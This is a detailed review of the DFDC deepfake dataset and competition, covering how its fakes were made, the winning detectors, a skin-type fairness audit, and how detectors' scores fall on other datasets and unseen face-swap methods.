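The team chose ten-second clips from the output and balanced gender and appearance across the parts of the dataset. Each clip has a single label, real or fake, even if it shows two people and only one of their faces was swapped.

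### The face-swap methods and their flaws

The DFDC fakes were made with five different face-swapping methods. Later papers often list eight manipulation methods, but that count includes the autoencoder twice, at two resolutions, plus a sharpening filter and a voice converter.

The autoencoder made most of the fakes. Like the public programs described earlier, it has one encoder and two decoders, but the shared part extends one layer past the narrowest point of the network. One version works on crops of 128 by 128 pixels and the other on 256 by 256, compared with 64 by 64 for the program used in FF++. Dolhansky and colleagues favoured this method because they wanted the mix to resemble the deepfakes in circulation, which people usually make with off-the-shelf autoencoder software such as DeepFaceLab. It also gave the best results over the widest range of footage, although it handled glasses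 and extreme poses poorly.

MM/NN (morphable mask/nearest neighbour) doesn't use a neural network to generate a face. It finds a similar source frame for each target frame and warps the source pixels until the facial landmarks line up with the target's. It keeps the eyes and mouth of the original video and adjusts the lighting with spherical harmonics, a compact mathematical description of light arriving from all directions. The face often has visible breaks, and sometimes the mask doesn't fit. By Dolhansky and colleagues' own definition, these clips would be cheapfakes, but they carry the same "fake" label as the rest.

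The other three methods use generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network generates images while a second learns to tell them apart from real ones, and training the two against each other makes the images more realistic.

- **Neural Talking Heads (NTH)** first learns, from many people, how to turn a set of landmark positions into a face. A short second round of training on a few pictures then fits it to one person. To make a fake, the program takes the landmarks from one video and draws the other person's face on them. Its quality was the most consistent of the three, but it tended to give everyone similar eyes and did poorly in dark scenes.
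- **FSGAN** uses separate networks to move the source's face into the target's pose, fill in missing areas, outline the face and blend it. The team used the published model with brief tuning for each source. It coped well with extreme head poses, which defeat the autoencoder, but its faces looked flat, and in dim light the skin tone was uneven.
- **StyleGAN** generates faces from points in an abstract space of possible faces. The team adapted it to project a fixed description of the source's identity into this space for every frame. Nothing told the generator where the target was looking, so the eyes wandered, sometimes in different directions. It also struggled to match the lighting, and gave the worst results of all.

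Dolhansky and colleagues suspected that GAN methods worked well only in evenly lit footage, such as interviews and news broadcasts. This was their own impression of tools from 2019, and the pandemic delayed the viewer study they had planned.

A small outside study gives some idea of how much the fakes vary in how convincing they are. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, picked 60 DFDC fakes in five grades, from very easy to very difficult to spot, and mixed them with 60 originals. They showed the clips to 60 people at their research institute in Switzerland, because the licence did not allow them to share the data outside. Viewers knew they were looking for fakes, but they recognised those in the hardest grade only 24.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the second-easiest grade. They judged 82.2% of the originals correctly. The researchers chose the clips by hand to cover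 all grades, so the study can't show how common the convincing fakes are.

### Sharpening, voices and blending

A random selection of fakes went through a sharpening filter after the swap. The filter took almost no computing time and, according to Dolhansky and colleagues, made the videos look much better.

Some clips also have a converted voice. The team chose these clips regardless of whether the face was real, and labeled a clip "real" if only its voice was artificial. Entrants could easily get this wrong, because Facebook kept the details secret until the competition closed. Mas Montserrat, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Deepfakes Detection with Automatic Face Weighting*, assumed that such clips were labeled "fake" and worried that they would add wrong labels to their training data.

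Every method produced a crop of 256 by 256 pixels, which the software pasted into a much larger frame using the edge-only Poisson blending described earlier. To set the blending area, the software reduced the face mask to its border and blurred that border with a Gaussian filter. The blending left the middle of the face as the generator had made it.

Because this step came after the swap, fakes from very different generators share the same kind of seam. A detector that learned to find that seam could do well on all of the DFDC's own methods without learning anything about how each one generates a face.

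### The splits

Dolhansky and colleagues assigned each person to only one part of the dataset and swapped faces only between people in the same part, so no actor in the test clips appears in the training clips.

| Part | Clips | Real | Fake | People | Face-swap methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 19,154 | 100,000 | 486 | autoencoder, MM/NN, NTH, FSGAN |
| Public test | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 214 | the same four and StyleGAN |
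| Private test, new DFDC footage | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 260 | the same four as in training |
| **Total from actors' footage** | **128,154** | **23,654** | **104,500** | **960** | |
| Private test, internet videos | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | unknown | unknown |

Facebook assembled 133,154 clips for the dataset, including internet videos. The usual totals, 128,154 clips and 104,500 fakes, count only the actors' footage. During the competition, entrants saw their scores on the public test set, which Dolhansky and colleagues also call the validation set. Scores on the private test set decided the winners. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the private set included makeup tutorials and paintings, which a detector might mistake for fakes.

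The training set is 84% fake and the test sets are half fake. A detector that used the training proportion as its answer, giving every clip a 0.84 probability of being fake, would have a log loss of about 1.0 on a balanced test, which is worse than the 0.693 for always answering 0.5. Entrants therefore had to rebalance the data. In *DeepFake Detection Challenge*, Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz describe how their team matched each real video with one randomly chosen fake made from it. Mas Montserrat and colleagues showed their network the real videos more often.

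### Augmentations and distractors

The training clips are undamaged, but Facebook altered about 79% of the clips in both test sets. It used eleven "augmenters", which change the picture, the sound or the file itself, and eight "distractors", which lay something over the picture.

The augmenters blur the video, change its brightness or contrast, add noise, rotate or mirror it, turn it grey, lower its resolution or encoding quality, alter the frame rate or remove the sound. The software applied them at random strengths to about 70% of the clips. About 30% received a distractor, such as moving text, shapes or dots, pictures, or faces of other people in the dataset. The 79% is consistent with the two choices being independent, since 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 of the clips would then receive neither.

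Six of the nineteen alterations appeared only in the private test: the grey conversion, the dots, the overlaid pictures, two social-media face filters (a dog and a flower crown), and the logos of YouTube channels that publish deepfakes. Facebook put the logos only on real videos. The rules forbade training on YouTube data, and a detector that had learned to associate these logos with deepfakes would label the real videos fake, revealing the violation.

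Across the submitted models, noise and overlaid faces were among the hardest alterations. The flower crown was the hardest distractor, although it hides only part of the forehead. The dog filter hides the nose and mouth, yet it caused less trouble than most others. Mirroring, blurring and rotation caused little trouble, probably because entrants commonly used them in training.

### Which clips later papers call "DFDC"

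After the competition, Facebook released the 5,000 actor clips from the private test, but not the internet videos. "DFDC" scores in later papers therefore cover only actors' footage and are not comparable with the competition's final results, which cover both halves of the private test.

Later papers sometimes use different clips as the DFDC test set. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022), which introduced SBI, calls its test set the "public test set" but lists 2,500 real clips and 2,500 fakes, the size of the released private half. Its results table lists SBI's AUC of 0.724 next to an AUC of 0.675 copied from *Learning Self-Consistency for Deepfake Detection*. That paper used 2,000 real clips and 2,000 fakes, the size of the actual public test set.

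Some researchers also leave out difficult clips. *Lips Don't Lie* (2020) kept only videos that show one person and in which the face and landmark detectors had worked. Using this easier selection alone raised SBI's AUC from 0.724 to 0.768, a gain as large as many of the differences between published detectors.

### What the design tests

The dataset is a good test of whether a detector works on people it has not seen, because it is large and strictly split by person. It is also a fairly demanding test of damaged video, since entrants trained on clean clips and could not know every alteration in advance. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) matched 4,945 of the private test clips to the actors' self-reported age and gender and to annotators' labels for skin tone and lighting. All five winning models had a higher log loss on people with the darkest skin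 type than on the whole sample.

The dataset does little to test detectors on new manipulation methods. In the half of the private test that Facebook released, every face-swap method also appears in training. StyleGAN is the only method that appears in a test set but not in training. It is used only in the public test, and its fakes were the least convincing. Facebook wanted the private test to include unfamiliar techniques, but only the internet videos in that test could contain them.

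Researchers outside Facebook can't easily fill this gap by training on three of the methods and testing on the fourth, as they routinely do with FF++. *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021) points out that the released data do not record which method made each fake. For the same reason, researchers can't check whether a good overall score hides a failure on FSGAN. Most of the fakes come from autoencoders, so a detector could miss every NTH and FSGAN clip and still get a respectable overall score.

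DFDC differs greatly from FF++, with different people, lighting, cameras, added damage and versions of the face-swap programs. FF++ does already contain autoencoder fakes, the main family of methods in DFDC. A low score on DFDC shows that a detector trained on FF++ does not transfer to this footage, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from the manipulation methods.

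## The 2020 DFDC competition and its results

Facebook ran the competition on the data-science contest site Kaggle from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020. Packt's *Introducing the competition* lists $1 million in prizes, half of it for first place. Dolhansky and colleagues count 2,114 teams, and Albumentations' list of AI competitions gives their total membership as 2,904. The winning systems are now more than six years old and were tested on fakes made with tools from 2019 or earlier.

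### The rules

Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on videos the teams never saw. The GitHub user sazio (2020) summarised the rules. A team could submit twice a day. Kaggle ran each program on the 4,000 clips of the public test, without internet access and for at most nine hours, and posted its log loss on a public leaderboard. Teams could use up to 1 GB of outside data, including pretrained networks, if it was free and open to everyone.

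At the deadline each team chose two final entries, which Facebook ran on 10,000 private test videos, a mix of actor clips and internet videos. Each entry had 90 hours on a single V100 graphics processor, or about 32 seconds per video, though most needed only about 3.6 seconds. The entry with the lowest log loss won. Dolhansky and colleagues report that 60% of the final entries scored 0.69 or lower, so the other 40% did no better than predicting a 0.5 probability of a fake for every video.

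### The announcement and the disqualified leaders

Facebook announced the results on 12 June 2020. Meta AI reported an accuracy of 82.56% for the best model on the public test and 65.18% for the winner on the private test, and said that no entrant had reached 70% on the private test. On its dataset page, Meta (2020) calls the 82.56% "average precision". Both names seem wrong, because the 82.56%, like the 65.18%, is probably a log loss converted to a probability. The corresponding log loss is 0.192.

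The winner's real accuracy was probably higher than 65%. In *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay re-ran the five winning systems on the 5,000 actor clips that Facebook released, and the winner's system labelled 92.68% of them correctly. Even with only 50% accuracy on the internet videos, it would have scored about 71% on the whole private test.

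The order of the teams also changed. The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. These changes came partly from the new videos and partly from disqualifications. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent 'Deepfake Detection Challenge' Winner* (2020) reports that Facebook removed the top two teams in the provisional final standings for using outside data that the rules did not allow.

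The first-place team, All Faces Are Real, had collected faces from YouTube videos whose licence permits commercial reuse and from a public set of Flickr portraits. It argued that it had followed the rule on outside data, which required only that the data be free to all entrants and that teams announce it on the forum before the deadline. Facebook relied on a separate rule about documenting winning entries and asked for permission from the people pictured, whom the team had no way of identifying. Selim Seferbekov, the eventual winner, had asked about YouTube videos on the forum and received no answer for three months, though Dolhansky and colleagues write as if the rules had plainly banned YouTube data. All Faces Are Real still appears in the final list, in seventh place with a log loss of 0.445, possibly because its other entry counted instead.

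### How the winning system worked

Seferbekov's system classified single frames and then combined the scores. He published the code, and Ecosyste.ms' *A prize winning solution for DFDC challenge* reproduces his description of it. He wrote that more complex approaches did worse on the public leaderboard.

Seferbekov's program took 32 frames from each video and found the faces with MTCNN, a small and fast face detector. Seferbekov thought another detector, S3FD, was more precise, but he couldn't find a version with a usable licence, and MTCNN was better suited to the time limit. Before looking for faces, the program reduced large videos to half their size and the largest to a third, and doubled the size of the smallest. It then cropped each face with a 30% margin on every side and resized the crop to 380 by 380 pixels.

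The crops went into EfficientNet-B7, then one of the strongest image-recognition networks. Its starting weights came from training on ImageNet and from Noisy Student, a method in which one network labels a large collection of unlabelled photographs and another learns from those labels with noise added during training. Seferbekov's training script produces five copies of the network, each with a different random seed, but Trabelsi and colleagues count seven in the final ensemble, the group of networks whose predictions were combined.

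During training he compressed, blurred, recoloured and rotated the crops, and blacked out parts of them. Some of these masks followed the facial landmarks and covered a meaningful part of the face. Others covered blocks of the image or the altered areas, which the program could locate by comparing each fake with its original. This pushed the network to use evidence from the whole face, because a network that checked only the mouth would fail whenever the mouth was blacked out.

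His rule for combining the 32 frame scores departs from the usual average in two situations:

- If at least 13 frames score above 0.8, the video's score is the average of those frames alone.
- If at least 29 frames score below 0.2, the score is the average of those frames alone.

In every other case the program takes the plain average. Suppose 14 frames score 0.95 and 18 score 0.10. The plain average is 0.47, but the rule gives 0.95. This lowers the log loss from 0.75 to 0.05 if the video is fake, and raises it from 0.64 to 3.0 if the video is real. On the public test, the rule cut the log loss of a single smaller network from 0.25 to 0.22. It doesn't help detect a forgery that covers only 4 of 32 frames, and it makes one that covers 3 frames harder to detect, because the program then ignores those frames.

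### The other four winners

**\WM/**, the team of Zhao, Cui and Zhou, placed second. They combined two Xception networks with a smaller EfficientNet and trained with WS-DAN, which finds the regions a network attends to and then either enlarges or removes them.

**NTechLab**, third, used three EfficientNet-B7 networks, one of which took seven frames at a time and did slightly better than the other two. According to NTechLab's own description, its early models began to overfit after two or three passes through the data. The remedy was to mix each fake face with the matching face from the original video:

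input = (1 − t) × real + t × fake

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end, and it also serves as the label. Both crops come from the same place in the same frame, so the background hardly changes with t and the network has to rely on the face. Mixing made the predictions less confident, so NTechLab added a formula that pushed them back towards 0 or 1. It also gave frames with confident predictions more weight in the average.

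**Eighteen Years Old**, fourth, combined several frame-based networks with SlowFast, a video network, and tuned the way it merged their scores to DFDC.

**The Medics**, who placed fifth, were two doctors, James Howard and Ian Pan. In their notes on GitHub's *DFDC* page, they describe seven networks that process short clips and one that processes single frames, although Dolhansky and colleagues count only three clip-based networks. They hoped that motion would generalize to unfamiliar manipulation methods better than pixel patterns. Their best clip network scored 0.341 alone on the public leaderboard, and the ensemble scored 0.253.

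Meta AI's announcement says that all five winners used EfficientNet, but The Medics, one of the five, tried it and chose another network. None of the five used traditional forensic evidence, such as the noise pattern of a camera's sensor.

Trabelsi and colleagues also found that the systems made different mistakes, with any two sharing at most 53% of their errors and The Medics sharing at most 27% with any other team. A majority vote between \WM/ and The Medics lowered the log loss on the actor clips to 0.138, from 0.179 for the best single system.

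### Reading the scores

The internet videos account for nearly all of the difference between the public and private results. The log losses are from Dolhansky and colleagues, and the accuracies are from Trabelsi and colleagues.

| Team | Private test, log loss | Actor clips, log loss | Internet videos, log loss | Actor clips, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 | 92.68% |
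| \WM/ | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 | 93.36% |
| NTechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 93.90% |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 | 92.58% |
| The Medics | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 | 90.86% |

On actor clips, the winners did about as well as the best model had done on the public test. New people and a few new kinds of damage to the video reduced their performance only slightly. On internet videos, Seferbekov's log loss was 0.661, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting a probability of 0.5 for every video, and NTechLab's was worse than 0.693. Yet the best AUC any entry reached on those videos was 0.734, well above chance.

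Both can be true because AUC doesn't measure how confident a detector is. A detector that output only "90% fake" or "10% fake", and was right on 73% of the videos in each class, would have an AUC of 0.73 and a log loss of 0.70. If it output "73% fake" and "27% fake" instead, its AUC would stay the same and its log loss would fall to 0.58.

The winning systems' confidence was justified on footage like their training data, where they were right more than 90% of the time. Seferbekov's frame rule and NTechLab's formula both push scores towards the extremes. The same pattern appeared when Trabelsi and colleagues tested the systems on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake videos from FF++. NTechLab's system labelled 70.60% of them correctly but had a log loss of 0.704. Seferbekov's labelled 75.24% correctly, with a log loss of 0.680.

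Better calibration would not have rescued these systems, however. An AUC of 0.734 leaves many real videos ranked above fakes, and this shows in the precision figures that Dolhansky and colleagues give for the internet videos. At a recall of 0.1, the winners' precision was between 0.93 and 0.98. At a recall of 0.9 it was between 0.54 and 0.58, against 0.50 for flagging everything. (The table's caption says that the column between these two is for a recall of 0.5 and its heading says 0.3, so those figures are unusable without the original data.)

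On 2,500 real and 2,500 fake internet videos, Seferbekov's system had a precision of 0.539 at a recall of 0.9, so it wrongly flagged about 1,925 of the real videos, or 77%. At a recall of 0.1, it wrongly flagged about five. If there were a hundred real videos for every fake, about 1% of the videos it flagged would be fake at a recall of 0.9, and about a third at a recall of 0.1.

### Did training on DFDC generalise?

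Dolhansky and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on DFDC can generalise to deepfakes from the internet. Their main evidence is the best AUC, 0.734, and the best average precision, 0.753; random scoring would give about 0.5 for both. An AUC that high on 5,000 videos can't be due to luck, so something the detectors learned from the actors did carry over to internet videos. But these are the best figures from several thousand entries, selected using the test results, so they overstate how well a typical entry performed.

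The DFDC paper also reports that entries with higher average precision on the actor clips tended to have higher average precision on the internet videos. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that progress on one carries over to the other. Many entries were close to random, so they did badly on both sets. Mixing them with working programs would produce a correlation even if, among the working programs, improving on the actor clips brought no further gain on internet videos.

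The five winners ranked in almost the opposite order on actor clips and internet videos. NTechLab was best on actor clips and worst on internet videos, while Seferbekov and The Medics were the two worst on actor clips and the two best on internet videos. This doesn't refute the correlation either, because all five had nearly the same total score, so a team that did better on one half had to do worse on the other.

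According to Fortune (2020), models that did well on the public test also tended to do well on the private one, and Facebook's researchers took this as a sign that the same techniques would work on deepfakes made by new methods. But half of the private test is the same kind of footage as the public test, so the scores would agree to some extent however the models did on the internet videos. The researchers also told Fortune that generalising to unseen techniques was still an open problem, which fits the log losses better. Because the internet videos are unreleased, nobody outside Facebook can check how hard they were or which programs made them.

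### People against the leading model

The best model of 2020 did poorly on unfamiliar videos, so Groh and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, tested whether people could do better. In two online studies, 15,016 participants tried to tell real videos from fake ones. People and the leading detection model were about equally accurate, but they made different mistakes.

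In one part of the work, 9,492 participants judged for themselves, then saw the model's estimate and could change their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) summarises the results as 66% accuracy for people alone, 65% for the model alone and 73% for people who had seen the model's estimate. But when the model was wrong, its estimate often made people less accurate. A detector that gives confident wrong answers on unfamiliar footage, as the DFDC winners did, therefore risks misleading the people who use it.

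These participants knew they were looking for fakes. In its own survey, *Diverse Misinformation* found that people who had not been told to look for them were right only 51% of the time. The 66% therefore better reflects how someone who is already suspicious would perform than how someone scrolling through a feed would.

Korshunov and Marcel found in 2020 that people and machines fail on different videos. They showed 120 DFDC clips to viewers and ran two detectors on the same clips, an Xception and an EfficientNet-B4 trained on other datasets. The detectors struggled with some of the fakes that viewers found easiest to spot.

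More recent comparisons favour people on video. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On phone recordings of everyday activities, people scored 0.784 and the detectors 0.537, close to chance. People also did better on DF40, a standard benchmark, but by a smaller margin. The result can reverse for still images. *Is this real?* found that people judged fake face images at chance level while an algorithm did very well, but that people beat an algorithm on videos, which it attributes to people making better use of motion.

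### Who gets wrongly flagged

Hazirbas and colleagues, whose 2021 audit found all five winners weaker on the darkest skin, used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from Type I, the palest, to Type VI, the darkest. Eight annotators rated each person. These are the log losses on the audited clips:

| Team | Type I | All clips | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.147 | 0.195 | 0.265 |
| \WM/ | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
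| NTechLab | 0.142 | 0.166 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.143 | 0.186 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.164 | 0.213 | 0.219 |

The dramatic rise in log loss on darker skin reported in the audit applies more to Type VI than to dark skin in general. Three of the five systems did about as well on Type V as on all clips, or slightly better, and all five did better on Type IV. The Medics' worst result was on Type III. Lighting doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because four of the five systems had a slightly lower log loss on dimly lit clips than on bright ones.

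The mistakes that matter most to the people filmed are real videos labelled fake, which the audit calls false negatives because it treats "real" as the positive class. Seferbekov's system made 246 of these errors on roughly 2,500 real clips, and NTechLab's made 142. People with Type V or VI skin appeared in 42% to 50% of the real clips each system wrongly flagged, although they make up about a third of Casual Conversations, the dataset the footage came from. The comparison is approximate because the audit does not report the share of these skin types among the matched test clips. All five systems wrongly flagged the same 38 real clips, half of which show people with Type V or VI skin.

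Hazirbas and colleagues could only suggest causes. The training data may have included fewer people with dark skin, and the teams had no skin-type labels for checking their models or rebalancing their data. Using such labels to correct the models may not be enough, since *The competition of fairness in AI face detection* warns that simply adding fairness techniques to a detector often fails when the fakes differ from those in training.

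## How far scores fall on other datasets and unseen methods

The DFDC winners trained on videos of Facebook's own actors and did poorly on videos from the internet. Most research since then has instead trained detectors on FF++, which is far smaller, and used DFDC and other datasets only for testing.

### The usual protocol

Researchers normally train a detector on the c23 version of FF++, which gives about 115,000 face crops at 32 frames per video. They then fix the detector's weights and compute a separate AUC on each of the other datasets, without giving it any labelled examples from them.

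Cross-dataset evaluation changes the people, cameras, lighting, compression and usually the face-swap programs together, so it is unclear which change caused a low score. Cross-manipulation evaluation keeps the footage similar and changes only the program. The simplest version leaves one of the four FF++ methods out of training and tests on it. Another tests on FaceShifter, a face-swap method from 2020, applied to the same FF++ videos. Both cover very few methods, so newer datasets apply dozens of programs to the same footage.

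### The test sets

Celeb-DF v2 is a standard first test. It has 590 real YouTube videos, mostly interviews with 59 celebrities, and 5,639 fakes made by swapping the celebrities' faces. All the fakes come from one improved version of the early face-swap program that produces larger faces, better colour matching and less flicker. The usual test split has only 178 real videos and 340 fakes.

*Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real videos from Celeb-DF v2 and expands the fakes to 53,196, made with 22 methods. Eight of the methods are face swaps, seven are reenactments, and seven make "talking faces", in which a soundtrack controls the face's movements. Because the real videos are the same, any difference between a detector's scores on the two datasets comes from the fakes.

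*DF40* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 deepfake methods: 10 for face swapping, 13 for reenactment, 12 for whole-face synthesis and 5 for editing features such as age or hair. The team ran 31 of the methods on footage or faces from both FF++ and Celeb-DF, so researchers can change the method and the footage separately.

KoDF is a Korean dataset with 62,166 real videos and 175,776 fakes from six methods, built because earlier datasets included few Asian people. The second version of the DeepSpeak dataset, by Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, is from 2025 and uses six generators.

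### The size of the fall

Yermakov and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on the same set of files, testing five detectors on 14 datasets. Three are variants of their own GenD, each built on a different pretrained image encoder. The others are Forensics Adapter, which adds a small network to CLIP to find blending traces, and Effort, which adjusts only the less important components of CLIP's weights. All five were trained on FF++, where their average video-level AUC over its four manipulation methods is between 0.939 and 0.989. On the other datasets, they average between 0.884 and 0.916.

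The table gives the lowest and highest score of the five on each dataset, and their average.

| Dataset | Year | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV | 2019 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| DFD (Google's actors) | 2019 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.964 |
| DFDC | 2020 | 0.822 | 0.873 | 0.854 |
| FaceShifter on FF++ footage | 2020 | 0.820 | 0.912 | 0.872 |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 2020 | 0.925 | 0.957 | 0.942 |
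| FFIW | 2021 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.922 |
| KoDF | 2021 | 0.849 | 0.897 | 0.872 |
| FakeAVCeleb | 2021 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.954 |
| DFDM | 2022 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| PolyGlotFake | 2024 | 0.849 | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| IDForge | 2024 | 0.908 | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| DeepSpeak v1.1 | 2024 | 0.818 | 0.901 | 0.857 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 2025 | 0.644 | 0.794 | 0.746 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 2025 | 0.756 | 0.895 | 0.826 |

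A detector with an average AUROC of about 0.9 can still do much worse on some datasets. Given one fake and one real video, the version of GenD built on CLIP rates the real one as more likely to be fake in about 2% of pairs on FF++, 5% on Celeb-DF v2 and 22% on DeepSpeak v2. Effort gets 36% of pairs wrong on DeepSpeak v2, not far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Older detectors lose much more. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, list Xception's frame-level AUC as 0.737 on Celeb-DF v2 and 0.708 on DFDC. Most of the other detectors from 2019 to 2022 in their table score within a few points of Xception on both datasets, regardless of which forgery traces they were designed to find.

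FaceShifter uses the same videos as FF++ and changes only the face-swap method, so it helps show how much the footage matters. The five detectors do worse on it than on Celeb-DF v2, even though Celeb-DF v2 also has new people and cameras. This is probably because the Celeb-DF v2 fakes come from the autoencoder family, which FF++ already includes.

### Newer datasets are not always harder

Yermakov and colleagues conclude that datasets have not become steadily harder with release year, and the table supports this up to 2024. DFDM, from 2022, is as easy as UADFV, from 2019. All five of DFDM's methods are autoencoders, so it contains no unfamiliar kind of fake despite its later release. IDForge, from 2024, is easier than Celeb-DF v2.

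The two 2025 datasets have the lowest averages, and Celeb-DF++ gives the clearer evidence that the manipulation methods cause the drop. Its real videos are unchanged, but adding 21 methods lowers the average from 0.942 to 0.826. Li and colleagues found the same kind of drop across 24 detectors trained on FF++, from 0.809 to 0.738. Forensics Adapter fell from 0.957 to 0.751, more than almost any other detector, and Effort fell from 0.938 to 0.851.

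Training on the newest fakes is not enough to make a detector work on other datasets. Yermakov and colleagues also trained a model on DeepSpeak v2 alone. It did well on DeepSpeak v2's own test videos but poorly on the older FF++, DFDM and Celeb-DF v2 datasets. The model trained on FF++ did as well or better over a wider range of datasets.

### DFDC scores from 2021 to 2026

DFDC is the other exception to any simple trend. Only DeepSpeak v2 and Celeb-DF++ have lower averages, although its fakes date from 2019.

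Published video-level scores on DFDC rose little from 2021 to 2023. FTCN scored 0.740 in 2021, RealForensics 0.759 in 2022, and TALL, which arranges several frames into one picture, 0.768 in 2023. RAE, which models the appearance of real faces, reached 0.802 in 2024. Larger gains came in 2025 with detectors built on large pretrained encoders. Effort scored 0.843, GenD 0.871 and Forensics Adapter 0.872.

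The 2026 results have not clearly improved on that. ConsistencyNet, the video model that measures how predictable a clip is, matches the 2025 leaders at 0.871. EISL, Chen and colleagues' CLIP-based detector, scores lower, at 0.856, but it beats Forensics Adapter on Celeb-DF v2 (0.969 against 0.957) and on the DFDC preview (0.940 against 0.929). Other groups are combining encoders. In *DBCF*, Gu, He and colleagues (2026) combine CLIP with DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, because they think CLIP captures a picture's overall content well but misses small local flaws.

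It is not settled why DFDC is still hard. Its footage of ordinary actors at home or outdoors cannot be the whole reason, because the preview has the same kind of footage and is much easier. SBI's published score is 0.862 on the preview and 0.724 on the full dataset, and Forensics Adapter's falls from 0.929 to 0.872. The full dataset added more people, more face-swap methods and a long list of deliberate alterations to the test clips, which may explain more of the difficulty.

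The alterations are a strong candidate, because they seem to interfere with the software that prepares videos for a deepfake detector. The face detector that Yermakov and colleagues used failed on 296 of the 5,000 DFDC clips, but on only 35 videos from the other 13 datasets combined. In similar clips where it does find a face, that face is probably often small, dark or badly aligned. A direct test would compare the same deepfake detector's scores on the altered and unaltered clips. The new face-swap methods may also matter, but the released data don't allow a separate test of their effect.

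### Unseen methods on familiar footage

DF40 shows what happens when the method and the footage change separately and together. Yan and colleagues trained Xception on nine face-swap methods applied to FF++ videos and tested it on fakes of three types:

| Test fakes | FF++ footage | Celeb-DF footage |
|---|---|---|
| The same face-swap methods | 0.991 | 0.922 |
| Reenactment | 0.892 | 0.657 |
| Whole-face synthesis | 0.810 | 0.642 |

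New footage alone lowers Xception's score by about 0.07, and switching to reenactment lowers it by about 0.10. If the two losses added up, Xception would score about 0.82 on reenactments of Celeb-DF footage, but it scores 0.657. Detectors can apparently still work fairly well when only the footage or only the manipulation method is new, so testing either change alone overestimates how well they do when both are new.

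Detectors also transfer unevenly between types of manipulation. When trained on reenactments instead, Xception scored 0.838 on face swaps made from FF++ footage but 0.481, slightly worse than guessing, on those made from Celeb-DF footage.

These are changes from one broad type of fake to another, but a new face-swap program is a more relevant test for a detector meant for face swaps. Chen and colleagues compare FF++-trained detectors on six such programs from DF40. The scores are frame-level AUCs. RECCE is a 2022 detector that learns to reconstruct real faces.

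| Detector | UniFace | e4s | FaceDancer | FSGAN | InSwapper | SimSwap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.644 | 0.690 | 0.447 | 0.879 | 0.633 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
| RECCE | 0.842 | 0.652 | 0.783 | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.730 | 0.781 |
| Forensics Adapter | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.908 |
| EISL | 0.917 | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.921 |

SBI does well only on FSGAN, which blends the new face into the old frame. SimSwap and FaceDancer generate the whole picture, including the background, so they don't leave the kind of seam SBI learned to detect. The two CLIP detectors' scores fall far less, and both still work on fakes from all six programs.

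Celeb-DF++ reports similar results with a different training set. Li and colleagues trained eight detectors on Celeb-DF, which has one face-swap method, and tested them on the other 21 methods, applied to the same celebrities' videos. On the seven new face-swap methods, Effort's video-level AUC averages 0.964 and never falls below 0.921. Xception averages 0.699, and on GHOST, a face-swap program from 2022, it is close to chance at 0.528. Effort's advantage is smaller on other types of fake. It averages 0.862 on reenactments and 0.706 on talking faces, and it scores 0.488, no better than guessing, on SadTalker, which animates a photograph from a soundtrack.

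Effort's frame-level average over the 21 methods falls with heavier compression, from 0.830 on the original files to 0.790 at level c35 and 0.701 at c45.

Results on face swaps made with unseen methods are therefore better than usually expected, at least for the newest detectors on clean video. These results do not carry over to other kinds of manipulation.

### How far the published scores are comparable

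Much of the apparent progress depends on numbers from different papers, and several things make those numbers hard to compare.

Li and colleagues scored the same detectors by frame and by video. On Celeb-DF v2, Xception has an AUC of 0.740 when each frame counts separately and 0.816 when the frame scores are averaged over each video. Across all 24 detectors, the averages are 0.748 and 0.809. GenD's 0.960 is a video-level score, so comparing it with Xception's usual frame-level 0.74 overstates the improvement by about 0.08. The difference between frame and video scores is smaller for strong detectors on DFDC, where Forensics Adapter scores 0.843 by frame and 0.872 by video.

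Authors usually copy rivals' scores from the rivals' papers, and copy any mistakes too. Yermakov and colleagues list LAA-Net at 0.869 on DFDC, but Chen and colleagues list the same score under the DFDC preview and leave LAA-Net's DFDC entry blank. The score more likely comes from the preview, since no other detector from 2024 in either comparison scores above 0.802 on the full dataset.

Effort and a video detector with the same first author have identical scores on four datasets across the two tables: 0.965 on DFD, 0.843 on DFDC, 0.909 on the DFDC preview and 0.921 on FFIW. The video detector is listed as P&P in one table and VB in the other. Their scores differ only on Celeb-DF v2. Detectors with such different designs are unlikely to match to three digits on four datasets, so at least one of the rows probably contains a copying error.

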